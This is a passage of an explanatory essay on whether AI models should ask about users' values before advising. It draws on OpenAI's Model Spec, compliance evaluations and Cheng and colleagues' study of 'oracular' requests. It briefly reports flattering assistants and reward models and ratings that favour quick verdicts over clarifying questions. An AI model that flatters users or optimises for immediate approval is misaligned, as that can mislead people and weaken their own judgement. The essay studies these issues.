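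In one of OpenAI's examples, a user on ChatGPT's free plan is thinking about paying for an upgrade, and mentions that they mostly want quick coding hints and help with emails, and that money is tight. OpenAI approves of a reply that offers to compare the plans and suggests the free one may be enough, and rejects one that urges the user to upgrade. The assistant doesn't need to ask anything because the user has already described their needs and budget. The example doesn't cover what the assistant should do if the user writes only "Should I upgrade?"

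In another example, a user asks the assistant to plan and book a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant sets out a plan that assumes non-stop flights and a total budget of $4,000, neither of which the user mentioned, and asks for corrections. In this draft-first design, the draft could act as an anchor, so a traveller who would have said $2,500 if asked may accept $4,000.

### Clarifying a task and asking about values

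The parent clearly wants to know which job to take, but hasn't said how much they care about free time. The assistant could therefore fully follow the rule about unclear intent without ever asking about values.

OpenAI's rules for assistants that act on a user's behalf do mention values, and they come close to a value-of-information rule, which says to ask when the answer is likely to improve the decision enough to justify the interruption. Before a complex task, the user and the assistant should agree on what the assistant may do and, in doing so, settle the "most consequential uncertainties about the user's goals and values". They should also avoid needless confirmations, because people who must approve every trivial step may start approving everything without thinking. If goals or values are still unclear, the assistant should keep the risk of irreversible harm low.

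But these rules cover damage the assistant might do itself. When the parent asks about the two jobs, the assistant only writes a reply, and the parent then turns down an offer that may never come back. So an assistant booking a hotel has clearer instructions to find out about trade-offs than one helping someone choose a job, even though the job matters far more.

### The October 2026 version

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values OpenAI reorganised the document around: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and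 care. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026), an article from a German trade site, describes a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec on what models should do with memories and earlier conversations. A model should reveal its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be expensive. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a company's bank details have changed. Models should distinguish what the user said from what the model inferred, and shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority.

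If models followed these rules, the parent would have much less reason to worry about hidden guesses. The assistant would have to state its guess or ask, and if the parent then told it to put evenings first, that instruction would override the guess.

OpenAI also kept objectivity as a default. Users can ask a model to take a particular perspective, but Newsroom America reports that the model shouldn't assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. This seems compatible with tailoring a recommendation to someone's values, as long as the facts stay the same.

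The new version also considers that people might want something different if they thought about it longer. OpenAI warns against models that optimise for immediate approval, but also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). A model should consider how the user might respond to a consequence they have overlooked, and can raise it with them, for example by mentioning that they might regret sending an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

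So the assistant may point out to a parent who is leaning towards the $90,000 job that they haven't mentioned their daughter. It shouldn't quietly advise them as though they had already changed their mind. This guidance is sensible, but it doesn't specify how hard the assistant should press the point or when the parent has reflected enough. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

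He also contrasts the document with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, saying that OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. He thinks this difference has, if anything, grown. An outsider can check fairly easily whether a model followed a rule to reveal its assumptions, but it is harder to check whether it behaved as a person of good character would, because good advisers differ over how much to ask before giving an opinion.

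OpenAI's guidance on unclear requests comes closest to the draft-first design, and keeps asking first for cases where a guess would be risky.

### How closely models follow the guidance

OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested how closely they follow it, using 596 short conversations that covered 225 of its provisions. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. By this measure, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

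These figures are weak evidence about whether models ask when they should. Guo and Wolfe don't report a separate score for asking, and with fewer than three conversations per provision on average, such a score would be very rough. Their tests also leave out assistants that take actions for the user, the ones to which OpenAI's rules about uncertain goals and values apply. Because OpenAI tells models to ask "as appropriate", a reply that asks the parent about evenings and one that simply picks a job might both pass.

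Other research suggests that models ask too little. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that language models rarely ask clarifying questions where a person would. In the chat logs that Baek and colleagues studied, Li and colleagues' tests and the COSHOP shopping benchmark, models often failed to ask or wasted the questions they did ask. However, none of this research reports how often models ask before giving personal advice, and a model might ask more or less often about a career than about a purchase.

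Some products let users correct the model instead of asking them questions first. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 Thinking can show a plan when it starts, so the user can redirect it before it finishes. A plan to "compare lifetime earnings" would show the parent that the assistant had misunderstood what mattered, but only if they noticed the plan and realised that it favoured money.

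### Requests that ask the AI to judge

Cheng and colleagues studied what people ask AI for. They call a request oracular if the user is asking the AI to supply the judgement, decision or words in a personal matter with no correct answer. For each kind of oracular request, they describe an alternative that leaves more of the thinking to the user. The examples in this table adapt their categories to the parent's situation.

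| Task | Oracular request | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | "Why do I dread the better-paid job?" | "What are some reasons people dread a new job?" |
| Judging what is right | "Is it selfish to want shorter hours?" | "How might different people see this?" |
| Choosing what to do | "Which job should I take?" | "How could I go about comparing these jobs?" |
| Expressing oneself | "Write a message telling my sister what I've decided." | "Make my message to my sister warmer." |

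These categories depend on who makes the judgement, not on what the AI knows about the user's values. An assistant that asked the parent ten careful questions and then recommended a job would still be giving an oracular answer, while one that only set out the facts about both jobs would not. The study is therefore more relevant to whether an assistant should recommend at all than to whether it should ask first.

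The researchers had a language model sort about 68,000 prompts from two public collections into nine categories. It agreed with each of two human experts a little over 70% of the time. More than 90% of requests for help understanding or judging something were oracular, compared with only about 45% of requests for help choosing what to do. The rest of these asked for things like options or likely consequences. Many people who want help with a choice don't ask for a recommendation, though they may rate an adviser who gives one as more helpful.

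The researchers also analysed 140,834 messages that 52 Americans had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. For a given person, the odds that a personal question was oracular rose by about 40% a year. If half of someone's personal questions were oracular one year, about 58% would be the next. Oracular requests didn't increase significantly as a share of all messages, partly because people less often asked the AI to write personal messages for them.

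Before seeing an analysis of their own messages, participants ranked the ways they used AI. As a group, they ranked asking it to decide for them third, but it was the most common use. They ranked asking for different perspectives second, but it was the second least common. Only 12 of the 52 correctly identified their own most frequent use. Some may have understood the categories differently from how the model applied them when sorting their messages, though 92% agreed the analysis was accurate.

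Many, though not most, were unhappy with what they saw. 23 said they used AI more than they ideally wanted, 25 said about the right amount, and 4 said less. Asked an open question about what they would change, 19 said they intended to make fewer oracular requests. One wanted models to work with them "through conversations and questions" instead of just giving answers. Asked how an AI should respond to personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and support for their own thinking, 22 leaned towards support, and 6 leaned towards direction.

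These participants weren't typical users. All regularly used AI for personal matters, had more than 50 past conversations with it, and were willing to upload their history. The analysis also divided their requests into "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and most people would probably rather think of their requests as the second kind. The researchers tried to avoid making participants feel judged, but these labels may have encouraged some of the regret.

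Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether people followed the answers, or whether those who asked for a verdict chose worse than those who asked for options. They also point out that a prompt alone can't show whether an AI's influence was legitimate. For example, a parent who has thought about the two jobs for a month may ask "Which should I take?" only to see whether the answer surprises them.

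The researchers think this is how traditional oracles helped people. They cite research in which people's feelings about a coin flip's result reflected what they already preferred. An assistant's draft recommendation could also reveal the parent's preference. They might feel disappointed on reading "take the better-paid job" and realise they wanted the other one. But the recommendation is harder to overrule than a coin flip because it comes with specific, confident reasons, which might persuade the parent to dismiss a useful disappointment.

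### Making answers less oracular

An assistant's behaviour seems to affect what people ask it for. Cheng and colleagues analysed conversations from an earlier three-week experiment with 1,015 people. Oracular requests made up 5.4% of messages to an assistant that flattered users and 5.5% to one that contradicted them, but 4.4% to one that did neither. The difference is small, but people were assigned to assistants at random, so the assistants' behaviour probably caused it.

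The researchers then tried two ways of making the answers less oracular. The simpler was to add a note about the user's goal to the prompt. Models gave fewer verdicts when told that the user wanted to figure the matter out themselves, and more when told that the user wanted a fast answer.

In another version, the model itself had to choose the goal (a fast answer, self-discovery or learning) before replying. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 assumed that the user wanted a fast answer 47% to 58% of the time, while four small open models did so no more than 8% of the time. The researchers ran this test on requests that had originally received oracular answers, so the figures may not apply to personal questions in general. Still, an assistant that assumes the parent is in a hurry has guessed something important about them. It could have asked, "Do you want my opinion, or help working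 it out?", which the parent could answer in seconds.

The second approach was further training. The researchers took about 6,800 prompts that had received oracular answers, generated a less oracular answer to each, and trained the four open models to prefer the new answers. This reduced oracular answers by about as much as the notes did, and the retrained models also asked more clarifying questions.

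### Why an immediate answer may win

That training had a drawback. Cheng and colleagues scored the answers with a reward model, a program that estimates how highly people would rate a reply. Developers can use such programs to train other models. The models that became least oracular got the lowest scores. Clarifying questions in particular scored badly because they are less immediately helpful.

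Training an assistant on such scores will teach it to answer instead of asking. Suppose that, as a reply to the parent's first message, a plausible recommendation scores 7 and a question about evenings scores 5. The question might lead to a recommendation worth 9 in the next reply, but if the developer scores only the first reply, training will favour the immediate recommendation.

People also preferred the more oracular answers, but only slightly. When 198 people compared original answers with less oracular ones from the retrained models, they chose the less oracular answer 46% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also cite a large analysis of conversations in which users could give higher ratings to exchanges that seemed to weaken their own judgement, such as when an AI wrote a sensitive personal message for them word for word. User ratings could therefore push a model in the same direction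 as the reward model.

Commercial pressure is harder to demonstrate. OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026 because it had observed that "users prefer faster responses". In February it announced that GPT-5.2 Instant would answer requests for advice more clearly and more reliably put the most important information first. In March it promoted GPT-5.4 as delivering what people asked for "with less back and forth". None of these changes was explicitly about asking questions, but a company that measures how quickly people get an answer will count a question as a delay, even if it saves several rounds of correction.

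However, companies don't always give people what they rate highly. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records that on the day the new Model Spec came out, OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for users on its free and cheapest plans. OpenAI's 2025 rules forbid models from pursuing revenue or pushing upgrades as goals of their own. But training can still reward a model for answering immediately because users like it, even if the model has no goal of making money.

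Asking more questions could also serve a company's interests by keeping people talking. In March 2026, OpenAI reduced teaser-style phrases such as "If you want…" in GPT-5.3 Instant's replies, which suggests that invitations to continue can annoy users or waste their time. Cheng and colleagues worry that an AI willing to discuss an unresolvable question forever may encourage people to brood over it. A parent who has already answered six questions about their values may need a recommendation more than another question.

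Developers could reduce the bias towards immediate answers by scoring whole conversations, or by asking raters a different question. When Cheng and colleagues asked which answer would better help people develop their own interpretation, the share choosing the less oracular one rose from 46% to 53%. That is a real shift, but 53% is too close to an even split to show that people thought the less oracular answers helped more.
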